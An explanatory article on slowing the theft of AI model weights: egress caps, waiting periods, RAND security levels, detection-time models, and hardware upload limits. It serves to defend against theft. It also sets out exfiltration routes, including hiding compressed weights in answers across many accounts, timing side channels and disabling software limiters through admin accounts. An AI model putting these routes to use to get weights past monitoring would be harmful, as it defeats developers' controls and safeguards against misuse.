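# Time delays and friction as defences against theft of AI model weights

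## What are model weights, and how would they be stolen?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Time delays and friction are security measures that make copying them slow. A leading model's weights fill very large files, so a developer that controls the connections out of its data centre can limit how quickly a copy could leave. A thief who needs months to copy the weights is easier to catch than one who needs an hour. These measures slow down an intruder who is already inside, but they do not keep intruders out.

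A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that series. They start out random, and training on an enormous amount of text gradually adjusts them until the model's output becomes useful. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) called them "massive matrices", or large tables of numbers. A computer called an inference server holds these tables and uses them to answer each question. Anyone with a copy of the tables and enough computing power can also run the model.

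### Why weights are worth stealing

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights from a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). The thief also needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thought it might be possible to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

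The larger worry is loss of control. While a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can filter dangerous requests, keep logs and suspend accounts. A thief who runs the stolen weights on other hardware avoids all of these controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the company's reason for guarding its weights, since a thief could hold, unmonitored, the long, repeated conversations that Anthropic considers most useful to someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon. The model's trained tendency to refuse such requests is stored in the weights, but Thiergart points out that whoever holds the weights can remove that tendency.

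No one can recall a leaked copy of the weights, either. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### How large the files are

The companies with the strongest models mostly do not publish their sizes, so the best public measure comes from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest of these when it came out in July 2026, according to Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Its size is easy to estimate:

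size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. Hugging Face's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion of them, with the weights in a 4-bit format. Four bits is half a byte, so the weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The extra 11 percent is probably the scaling factors that a 4-bit format needs, plus some parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

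Parameter counts overstate how fast the files are growing. The previous model in the series, Kimi K2, had 1 trillion parameters and took up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*), or about one byte per parameter. In a year the number of parameters grew by a factor of 2.8, but the download grew only by a factor of 1.6, because each parameter now takes about half the space. Not every new model is bigger. In October, Stanciuc (2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*) reported the release of Mistral Large 4, which has the same parameter count as Kimi K2 had fifteen months earlier. The defence depends on the files being large, and RAND warned that limiting the rate of output might stop being workable if much smaller models became dangerous to release.

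For now, model weights are very large files. A 16-character password takes up 16 bytes, and Kimi K3 is about a hundred billion times larger. A thousand-line source-code file is perhaps 40 kilobytes, so Kimi K3 is as large as some 39 million of them. A thief can read a password over the telephone or photograph a page of code, but has to move weights through a cable or carry them out on storage devices.

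The same comparison shows that these measures cannot protect training methods, which include some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Thiergart notes that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that such know-how leaks through conversations and glimpsed screens, and that slowing the network does nothing to prevent this.

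### The stages of a theft

RAND lists 38 methods that could contribute to a theft of weights. Most real operations would combine several of them, and the thief would typically get in, gain privileges, reach the weights and then get them out.

Entry means gaining a foothold somewhere in the organisation. Anthropic plans for attacks on employees' laptops and phones, its outside software and suppliers, its offices, and its internet-facing servers and cloud services. The weak point can be mundane. RAND gives the example of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. Its breach began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

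An intruder's first foothold seldom gives access to the weights, so the intruder has to gain privileges by taking over more accounts or widening the permissions of the first one. A dishonest employee may start with a foothold or already have the necessary privileges. One defence is two-party control, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else to authorise the request, and the permission expires after a limited time.

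Next the thief must reach a system that holds the weights in usable form. RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places and letting even authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult.

The last stage is exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the protected system. In earlier stages the intruder needs to move only small things, such as commands, stolen passwords and fragments of code. A slow connection barely hinders these transfers, but it does hinder moving a terabyte, so delay acts mainly at the last stage, when the other defences have already failed. Anthropic gives this reason for limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its weights. It expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's other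 security.

Defending model weights involves four separate jobs. Prevention stops the thief from getting in or getting further. Detection alerts the defender that something is wrong. Delay makes the theft take longer, and response ends it, for instance by cutting the connection. Delay alone does not stop a theft, because a patient thief with a slow connection will still get the whole model if nobody is watching. The delay needed depends on the response time, which is the time from the first alarm to the moment the theft is stopped.

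But delay and detection reinforce each other. A thief must either exceed the limit, which should set off an alarm, or stay under it and remain inside for a long time, with more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic also reports that building its limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made it better at spotting and handling intrusions generally.

### Three kinds of friction

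An **egress cap** is an enforced limit on how much data may leave a protected system over its network in a given time. RAND describes a server with two connections, one for researchers to send in code and data, and one for them to receive results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. They can run whatever they like on the weights inside, but little data can leave. The limit works out at about 110 bytes a second (RAND writes "100 bits", apparently a slip for bytes), or 3.5 gigabytes a year, roughly 0.2 percent of Kimi K3. At that rate, the thousand-line source file would take six minutes to transfer.

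A **withdrawal limit** restricts how much of an asset each person, account or site may take out in a given time. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte of output per approved researcher per month, to use as the researcher wishes, with a hard limit on how many accounts get a quota, for example 50. The limit on accounts matters as much as the quota, because a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes a month.

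A **waiting period** is a fixed time between a request and its execution, during which someone can cancel the request. It usually applies to data transfers, but RAND applies it to changes in the code that controls access to the weights, and says at least 24 hours should pass between proposing a change and approving it. This is meant to stop an intruder who controls several employees' computers from proposing a malicious change on one at night and approving it on another. Two-party control fails there because the intruder acts as both parties, but a day's wait gives real colleagues time to see the change and block it. For authorised copying of a complete model, such as to a new data centre, RAND asks for approval by several people, including a senior executive, but sets no fixed wait.

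Another difference between waiting periods and caps is that a day's wait works as well on ten lines of code as on a terabyte of data. RAND's version also takes effect before any weights have started to move.

### RAND's security levels

How strict such measures should be depends on who the thief is. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and arrived at five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which give a rough scale for each kind of operation.

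| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
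| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and Thiergart guessed a year later that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3.

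RAND first includes limits on output volume at SL3, the first level that covers insider threats, as one of several options. A developer may let researchers run arbitrary code on the weights if total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. It may instead allow only narrow interfaces that its security team has reviewed, or confine the work to an isolated network. At SL4, the limit is compulsory for every continuous connection between the protected system and the outside world, and hardware must enforce it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests a total limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year and says the right threshold needs more research.

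SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where special tamper-proof hardware holds them. It lets no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave that network by any route, including disks carried out by hand. For a one-terabyte model, that is more than SL4's limit of 50 gigabytes (5 percent) a year, but SL5 extractions are rare, and several people must review and approve each one.

RAND also suggests setting these limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than their actual file size. A thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model, and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A model like Kimi K3 already comes in 4-bit form, so part of this reduction is already reflected in its file size.

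RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts over limits on output. Some called the limits an extremely useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to it. The concern about legitimate work is understandable, since for a model the size of Kimi K3, a limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year allows about 2.5 kilobytes a second, perhaps enough for a dozen chatbot answers at a time. RAND did not settle the dispute and kept the limits in its recommendations.

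## How much delay do defenders need?

Designers of physical security systems have dealt with the same question for decades. A fence or a vault door only delays an intruder, and guards must use that delay to respond. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) states the rule for nuclear facilities that the alarm must reach the guards while the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. Security engineers call this timely detection. Delay before the alarm does not help the guards, even if the intruder spends an hour cutting through a fence that has no sensor.

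### Sandia's EASI model

Bennett and Sasser worked at Sandia Laboratories, a US government research centre. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method that Bennett (1977) introduced in *EASI*. It estimates the chance that guards arrive in time and is simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator of the 1970s.

The planner picks a route to the target and splits it into tasks, such as crossing a yard or breaking through a door. Each task gets an expected duration and a measure of how much that duration varies. Some tasks begin at a sensor. For each sensor, the planner multiplies the chance that it detects the intruder by the chance that the message gets through to the guards. This gives the chance of an alarm, P(A). The planner then adds up the remaining tasks to find how long the intruder still needs, and compares this with the guards' response time. Both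 times are uncertain, so the comparison produces another probability, P(R|A), the chance that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes, given an alarm. For one sensor, the chance of interrupting the intruder is:

P(I) = P(A) × P(R|A)

If there are several sensors, the planner adds up their contributions, counting each later sensor only when the earlier ones raised no alarm.

In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur gets through a fence, crosses open ground under a camera, and breaks through an outer and an inner door. The guards need 4 minutes on average to respond.

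| Sensor | Chance of an alarm | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that guards arrive in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera over the open ground | 27% | 7.6 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| Outer door | 87% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Inner door | 87% | 0.1 minutes | Practically zero |

The whole attack takes 10.6 minutes, more than twice the response time, but the guards interrupt it only 35 percent of the time. This is because the reliable door sensors raise the alarm too late, and the camera, which would raise it early enough, usually fails to detect the saboteur.

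Bennett and Sasser then calculate that a better camera, with an 80 percent chance of detection instead of 30, would raise the chance of interruption to 75 percent, and that cutting the response time to 2 minutes would raise it to 91 percent. They do not try a longer delay, but by their formulas, one more minute at the inner door would raise the chance of interruption from 35 to 87 percent, because the alarm at the outer door would then come 36 seconds early instead of 24 seconds late. Adding that minute at the fence would not change the chance of interruption, because the fence comes before the first sensor.

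The last step in stealing model weights is transferring them out of the data centre. This is the best step to delay, because an egress cap that lengthens it gives defenders more time to respond to every earlier alarm, whether the intruder set it off by breaking in or by taking over an account. Alarms during the transfer are less useful the later they come, since an alarm on day 95 of a 100-day transfer leaves the defender only five days.

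EASI covers one route at a time, but an intruder can choose another. For example, slowing a network connection does little to stop someone who can walk out with a disk. Sandia's later training tool, *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, therefore searches for the route with the lowest chance of interruption.

### How long would a theft take?

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple model of the last task. They start from a bad situation for the defender. The thief already controls an inference server and can read the weights on it, but has nobody in the building to plug in a disk. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the stolen data has to look like ordinary answers. The thief therefore opens many accounts with the service and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts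 receive (hidden leakage). The number of days this takes is:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits and c is the compressed fraction, the compressed size divided by the original size. E is the output that each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses, and s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the thief each day, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is:

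(1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues chose numbers to resemble an attack on GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes M = 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They also assume that a text-only service sends each user ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. In their model, the thief can run up to 200,000 accounts, 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and hide stolen data in a tenth of the output.

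Through these accounts, the thief extracts a total of 4.8 billion bits (600 megabytes) a day. At that rate, extracting the full file takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief can compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes about 188 days.

Brown and colleagues assume that the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1 percent. The thief then has a 0.25 percent chance of getting the full file out unnoticed, and an 83 percent chance with the compressed file. The chance for the compressed file falls to 15 percent if p is 1 percent, and to less than 0.01 percent if p is 5 percent. Small changes in either the delay or p greatly change the thief's odds, because the chance of staying unnoticed shrinks every day for months.

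Several of these inputs favour the thief. Brown and colleagues describe compression to 1/32 of the original size as extreme, and 200,000 accounts is their upper limit. With 2,000 accounts, even the compressed file would take 51 years to steal. The 1/32 figure is also relative to weights stored at 16 bits, so it leaves half a bit per parameter. Kimi K3 is already stored in a 4-bit format, so compressing it to half a bit per parameter would shrink the file only about ninefold. At 600 megabytes a day, that file would take about 290 days to steal.

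The choice of a text-only service, however, favours the defender. Brown and colleagues also estimate the daily output of users who receive images, speech and video, and with those estimates their formula gives much shorter times.

| What each user receives in a day | Bits per user per day | Full file | Compressed to 1/32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
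| The same, plus one image | 12 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last row describes a possible future service. The rows that include images, speech or video assume that the servers holding the weights have enough bandwidth to send these as well as text. Brown and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid giving those servers the extra bandwidth by sending the media from separate machines.

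### Adding the response time

The formula treats the first detection as the end of the theft. In practice somebody has to look at the alarm, decide that it is real and cut the connection. If this response time is R days, the alarm must come before day T − R, and the thief's chance of success becomes:

(1 − p)^(T − R)

If T is shorter than R, the thief always succeeds, however good the detection is.

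The response time R hardly matters when a theft takes months. With the compressed file, the text-only service and p at 1 percent, the thief's chance of success is about 15 percent if R is one day and 21 percent if R is 30 days. R matters more than anything else when the theft takes only 3.7 days, as in the row with images, because a team that needs four days to act will be too late even if the alarm goes off at the start.

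Turning the formula round gives the delay that a defender needs. To hold the thief's chance of success down to q, the theft must last at least:

T = R + ln(q) / ln(1 − p)

The delay has to cover the defender's response time plus enough days for the alarm to go off. Suppose the defender accepts a 1 percent chance of losing the weights. If p, the chance that the alarm goes off on a given day, is 1 percent, the delay must allow 458 days for the alarm. Raising p to 5 percent reduces that to 90 days, which shortens the total delay by about a year.

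### Testing the assumptions

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a link between the thief's speed and the risk of detection, which could matter a great deal. If copying twice as fast doubles the daily chance of detection, the thief runs twice the risk for half as many days. The overall risk is then about the same, and slowing the thief down achieves nothing by itself. Real detection probably depends partly on how long the intruder stays, since an administrator may stumble on an unfamiliar program, and partly on how much data moves. Delay increases only the chance of the first kind of detection.

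The risk of detection may also rise faster than the transfer speed, since a sudden burst of data is much easier to notice than a slow transfer. A careful thief would then go slowly even without a speed cap, so a cap would add delay only if it were lower than the speed the thief would have chosen.

The assumption that p is constant is doubtful too. A method of hiding that has worked for 100 days will probably work on day 101. Thieves also differ in stealth, and those who reach the weights are likely to be the stealthy ones. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) also suggests this. In its simulation of intruders and network defenders, an intruder succeeds only if it is several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting it.

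A defender who plans with a single best guess for p will tend to underestimate the thief's chance of success. If the defender thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent, the average is 2.55 percent, and the formula for the compressed file then gives the thief less than a 1 percent chance. But the thief's chance is 83 percent if p is 0.1 percent and almost zero if p is 5 percent, which averages to about 41 percent.

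Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This assumption is uncertain, since RAND warned that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If a quarter of the compressed file were enough, the theft would take 47 days, and with p at 1 percent the thief would succeed 62 percent of the time instead of 15. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a file compressed to 1/32 of its size has already lost nearly everything that can be removed without serious damage. Still, a thief cut off after copying 90 percent of the file keeps that part and may find another way to get the rest.

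### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before people can step in. In the paper's example, a thief who controls 10,000 servers has each one send out a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to notice and stop it. A slow theft lasts months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

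The defender wants to push thefts from the fast regime towards the slow one. Rinberg and colleagues propose doing this with inference verification, which means re-running a sample of the model's answers on trusted machines to check that the model produced them. They estimate that, for a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from one day to more than 200.

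Ordinary break-ins give some idea of how fast thieves work. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, found that the fastest intruders went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, four times faster than a year before. These intruders were after ordinary company data, so the figure shows how soon copying can begin, but not how long it would take to copy a terabyte through a capped connection. It suggests that defenders cannot count on catching a thief before the copying starts, so the transfer has to be slow enough to give them much of the time they need to detect it.

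*Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases by the security company Sophos, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, found that data theft came about 79 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack. The previous year's review (Sophos, 2025) reported medians of 73 hours and 2.7 hours. In Bennett and Sasser's terms, these detections are like door sensors that go off just after the saboteur has finished. In theory, defenders could have interrupted many of these thefts if the transfer had taken two hours longer, plus the time needed to respond.

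A slower transfer may not have helped in some of these cases, because the alarm probably came from the attackers. Many of the cases involved ransomware, in which criminals reveal the break-in by encrypting the victim's files and demanding money. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that attackers told the victim about the break-in in 14 percent of investigations, and in 44 percent of those involving ransomware. If a slower transfer had also delayed the ransom note, the alarm would still have come too late, and a thief of model weights has no reason to send a note.

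The response time also has to be achievable outside business hours, when Sophos found that 79 percent of data thefts took place. A team that can cut a connection within an hour on a weekday morning may need much longer at night or on a weekend.

For slow thefts, the most useful figure is dwell time, the time an intruder is inside before someone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average.

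A median dwell time converts easily into the daily chance of detection, p, if p is constant. Half of the intruders are still undetected after one median dwell time, a quarter after two, and 1 percent after about 6.6.

| Median time to detection | Daily chance p | Delay for a 10% chance of success | Delay for a 1% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (all of Mandiant's investigations) | 4.8% | 47 days | 93 days |
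| 122 days (espionage) | 0.57% | 405 days | 811 days |
| 693 days (implied by the p of Brown and colleagues) | 0.1% | 2,301 days | 4,603 days |

Response time adds to each of these delays. Brown and colleagues' value for p looks pessimistic next to Mandiant's figures, though perhaps not absurdly so given the BRICKSTORM cases. A single constant p also fits badly, as the spread between the first two rows shows. If every intruder faced a 4.8 percent daily chance of detection, only about one in 400 would last 122 days, the median for spies.

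The espionage row is the relevant one for a developer worried about theft by states. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so a thief who compressed the weights to 1/32 of their size would need 228 days to extract them. With p at 0.57 percent, that thief would still succeed 27 percent of the time.

The true p for weight theft could be higher or lower than these figures. Dwell times cover only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the real median is longer. But Mandiant's cases come from company networks with varied daily activity, whereas an inference server does one job. Brown and colleagues expect unusual behaviour to stand out more there, although they add that the server's workload fluctuates enough to hide some of it.

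A slow theft can also take longer than the period for which the defender keeps logs. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep theirs for only 90 days. To notice that a few hundred accounts have together received a suspicious amount of data over six months, a defender needs six months of records.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

If detection fails, a long delay may still help, because a stolen model loses value every month. Once an open-weight model that anyone can download for free is as good as the stolen one, the thief has gained little.

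Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap depends on what is measured. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

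A thief who starts on the day of a model's release has between four and ten months before free models catch up. According to the detection table, defenders need only three months of delay against ordinary criminals, and they will probably detect the theft before free models catch up. Against spies they need more than two years, and the model will be out of date long before then. A spy who needed ten months would still escape detection about 18 percent of the time, but by then anyone could get an equally good model for free.

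Falling running costs make an old model even less attractive to a thief. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and performed similarly on its tests. At advertised prices, tasks that both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. These prices include profit, so a thief's costs of running the two models might compare differently. More generally, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of equal performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 each year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

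Defenders should not rely too heavily on this loss of value. The four to ten months are counted from a model's release, so a thief who steals the weights while the developer is still testing the model has longer before open-weight models catch up. The gap would also widen if the companies behind the best open-weight models stopped publishing them. The gap is also an average, and may not hold for the capability that matters most. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

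The months before free models catch up are also when a theft could do the most harm. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capabilities spread without safeguards. A thief who steals a model in the first week has it for nearly all of that time, while one who needs five months may have only a few weeks before free models match it.

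## How does a cap on outgoing data work, and how low can it go?

Cryptographers have also proposed using size to protect encryption keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock data. An ordinary key takes up only 16 or 32 bytes, so spyware that finds it can send it out in a single message. In 2013 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed deliberately making such secrets enormous. He assumed that some spyware would always get in undetected but would have only a slow connection to the outside world. He therefore suggested that a secret like the recipe for Coca-Cola should fill a terabyte instead of a kilobyte.

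### Big-key cryptography

Cryptographers call this approach big-key cryptography. It is based on the bounded retrieval model, which assumes that a thief can retrieve only a limited amount of data. *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) uses this model to design a practical encryption scheme.

The sender and the receiver share a large key, for example one terabyte. To encrypt a message, the sender's computer draws a random number, which determines about 500 positions in the key. The computer reads the bit at each position and turns these bits into an ordinary short key, which it uses to encrypt the message. It sends the random number with the message so that the receiver can look up the same positions. Encryption stays fast because the computer reads only a tiny part of the large key for each message.

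A thief who has copied part of the key knows some of those bits and has to guess the rest. Bellare and colleagues proved that the chance of guessing them all is about:

2^(−p × w)

Here p is the number of positions, and w depends on how much the thief has copied. If the thief has sent out half as many bits as the key contains, w is about 0.168. With 500 positions, the thief's chance is then about 2^−84, or less than one in ten trillion trillion. This holds even if the thief sends out a cleverly chosen summary of the key instead of copying half of it.

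*Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption* (Champion, Waters and Wu, 2025) points out that the scheme requires users to store the huge key on all their devices. AI developers need no extra storage, since they have to store the weights anyway. In other respects, weights are harder to protect than a big key. A thief can compress them, which is impossible with a random key, and half a model may be worth having, whereas the scheme makes half a key useless. The theory also assumes that the thief has a narrow connection, but an AI developer has to create that limit.

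### Greenblatt's proposal

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, applies similar reasoning to AI models. In the most ambitious version, the developer caps the total data that the inference servers can send out over the model's lifetime at less than the size of the model. Even a thief who took over every server could not get all of the weights out through the network. This works only if the model's normal output fits under the cap, which Greenblatt argued might be the case for a company's best model.

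The argument depends on how developers spend their computing budgets. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb from research at DeepMind, a given training budget produces the best model when the developer trains on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Greenblatt expected the finished model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly far fewer. If use were heavier than that, the developer would probably gain more by training a better model. Most of the tokens processed in use are prompts, which the model reads, and only the tokens it writes have to be sent out.

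For a model with a trillion parameters, the rule gives about 20 trillion training tokens. Suppose the model processes the same number of tokens in use, and a tenth of them are output. At 2 bytes per token, its lifetime output is 4 terabytes, or four times the size of the weights if each parameter takes up one byte. If it processes 100 times as many tokens, its output is 400 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt concluded that the output would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, and called this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal. Companies also run smaller, cheaper models that produce much more text relative to their size, and a cap would protect those less well.

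Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with weights of 100 terabytes, a hundred times his figure for GPT-4. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, its output would be 800 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is 1,600 terabytes, or 16 times the size of the model. His optimistic case also included very strong compression of the text, which would shrink the output to a tenth of the model's size.

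Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of providing a cheap and strong guarantee that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave limiting and compressing uploads about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Both figures are personal guesses, and he wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the essay, though he had discussed the proposal with several.

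### How to enforce a cap

A cap on one cable is useless if a thief can get the data out another way, so enforcement starts with the building's design. Greenblatt describes a data centre with a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. The other walls are thick concrete, and a metal shield blocks radio signals. Once the centre is running, nothing physical leaves it except people, and guards search them on the way out.

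The outgoing cable should be physically slow, so that copying the whole model would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. Incoming traffic can use separate cables, ideally ones that can only carry data inwards. Ordinary data-centre connections are much too fast. A single 100-gigabit link could send out all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about two minutes.

The developer then has to count the outgoing data. Greenblatt suggests putting splitters on the optical fibre to send copies of the signal to several independent counters, so that an intruder who tampers with one cannot hide the traffic from the others. Some counters should come from an unusual manufacturing process, in case the usual hardware contains a backdoor. The counters need no internet connection, because staff can read the total from a screen.

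Traffic varies during the day, and a fixed speed limit has to be high enough for the busiest hour. A developer can set a tighter limit with a token bucket, a common way to limit data rates that Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, recommends for this purpose. The "tokens" here are permissions to send data, not fragments of words. The bucket gains permissions at a steady rate r until it holds a maximum of B, and every byte sent uses up one of them. When the bucket is empty, data can leave only as fast as new permissions arrive. The most that can leave in a period of length t is:

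B + r × t

Suppose the bucket gains permission to send 10 megabytes every second and can hold up to 36 gigabytes' worth. If demand rises to 15 megabytes a second, a full bucket lasts two hours. Over any 24 hours, at most 900 gigabytes can leave the site (36 from the bucket and 864 from the steady supply). A fixed limit of 15 megabytes a second would allow the same peak but let out up to 1,296 gigabytes a day. With the bucket, a thief who took over the whole connection would need at least 42 hours to copy Kimi K3.

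A byte counter misses information that a thief encodes in other ways, such as in the timing of messages. Security engineers call these routes side channels. The amounts are probably small. If the site sent a billion messages a day and the timing of each carried ten extra bits, the thief would gain 1.25 gigabytes a day, or 0.14 percent of the site's budget. Greenblatt thinks developers can keep side channels negligible, but adds that they may have to keep intruders out of the computers that operate the cable. That is a stricter requirement than for counting bytes, which takes only one working counter.

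In their paper on inference verification, Rinberg and colleagues add a "one in, one out" rule, under which every message that leaves an inference server must match an incoming request. A compromised server therefore cannot send data unprompted. Someone outside has to keep requesting it, and the developer can investigate the accounts that made those requests.

### Why the limit should be in hardware

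An intruder with administrator rights on the computer that enforces a software limit can raise the limit, switch it off or falsify the records. But a slow cable limits the data rate physically, so its limit still holds when the intruder controls every server in the building.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee in terms of information. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This holds whatever the method of attack, even if the defender never detects the theft.

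A simple limit is also easy to check. Rinberg estimates that a limiter needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the wire itself is slow enough. An ordinary server runs millions of lines of code, and nobody can be sure that they are free of exploitable mistakes.

But the limiter only caps the number of bytes sent, so a thief can still get more out by compressing the weights. It also covers only the routes that pass through it, so a dishonest technician could bypass it by swapping a cable. A hardware limiter is not enough if staff can change its settings over the network, because a thief who takes over the management account can raise the limit.

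### The draft SL5 standard

A draft standard now includes hardware limits of this kind. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They published version 0.1 in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and adds guidance for AI developers.

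Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", applies to weight enclaves, the isolated parts of a network that contain the systems with direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay in even if nobody detects an attempt to steal them. Developers should also monitor traffic and look for hidden leakage, but the hardware limit still protects the weights if those measures fail. NIST's own text for the control requires organisations to test whether data can get out.

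The guidance assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If this is not true for a developer, they need other controls. The draft gives no figure for the limit. Each organisation must choose one to suit the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds among their open questions.

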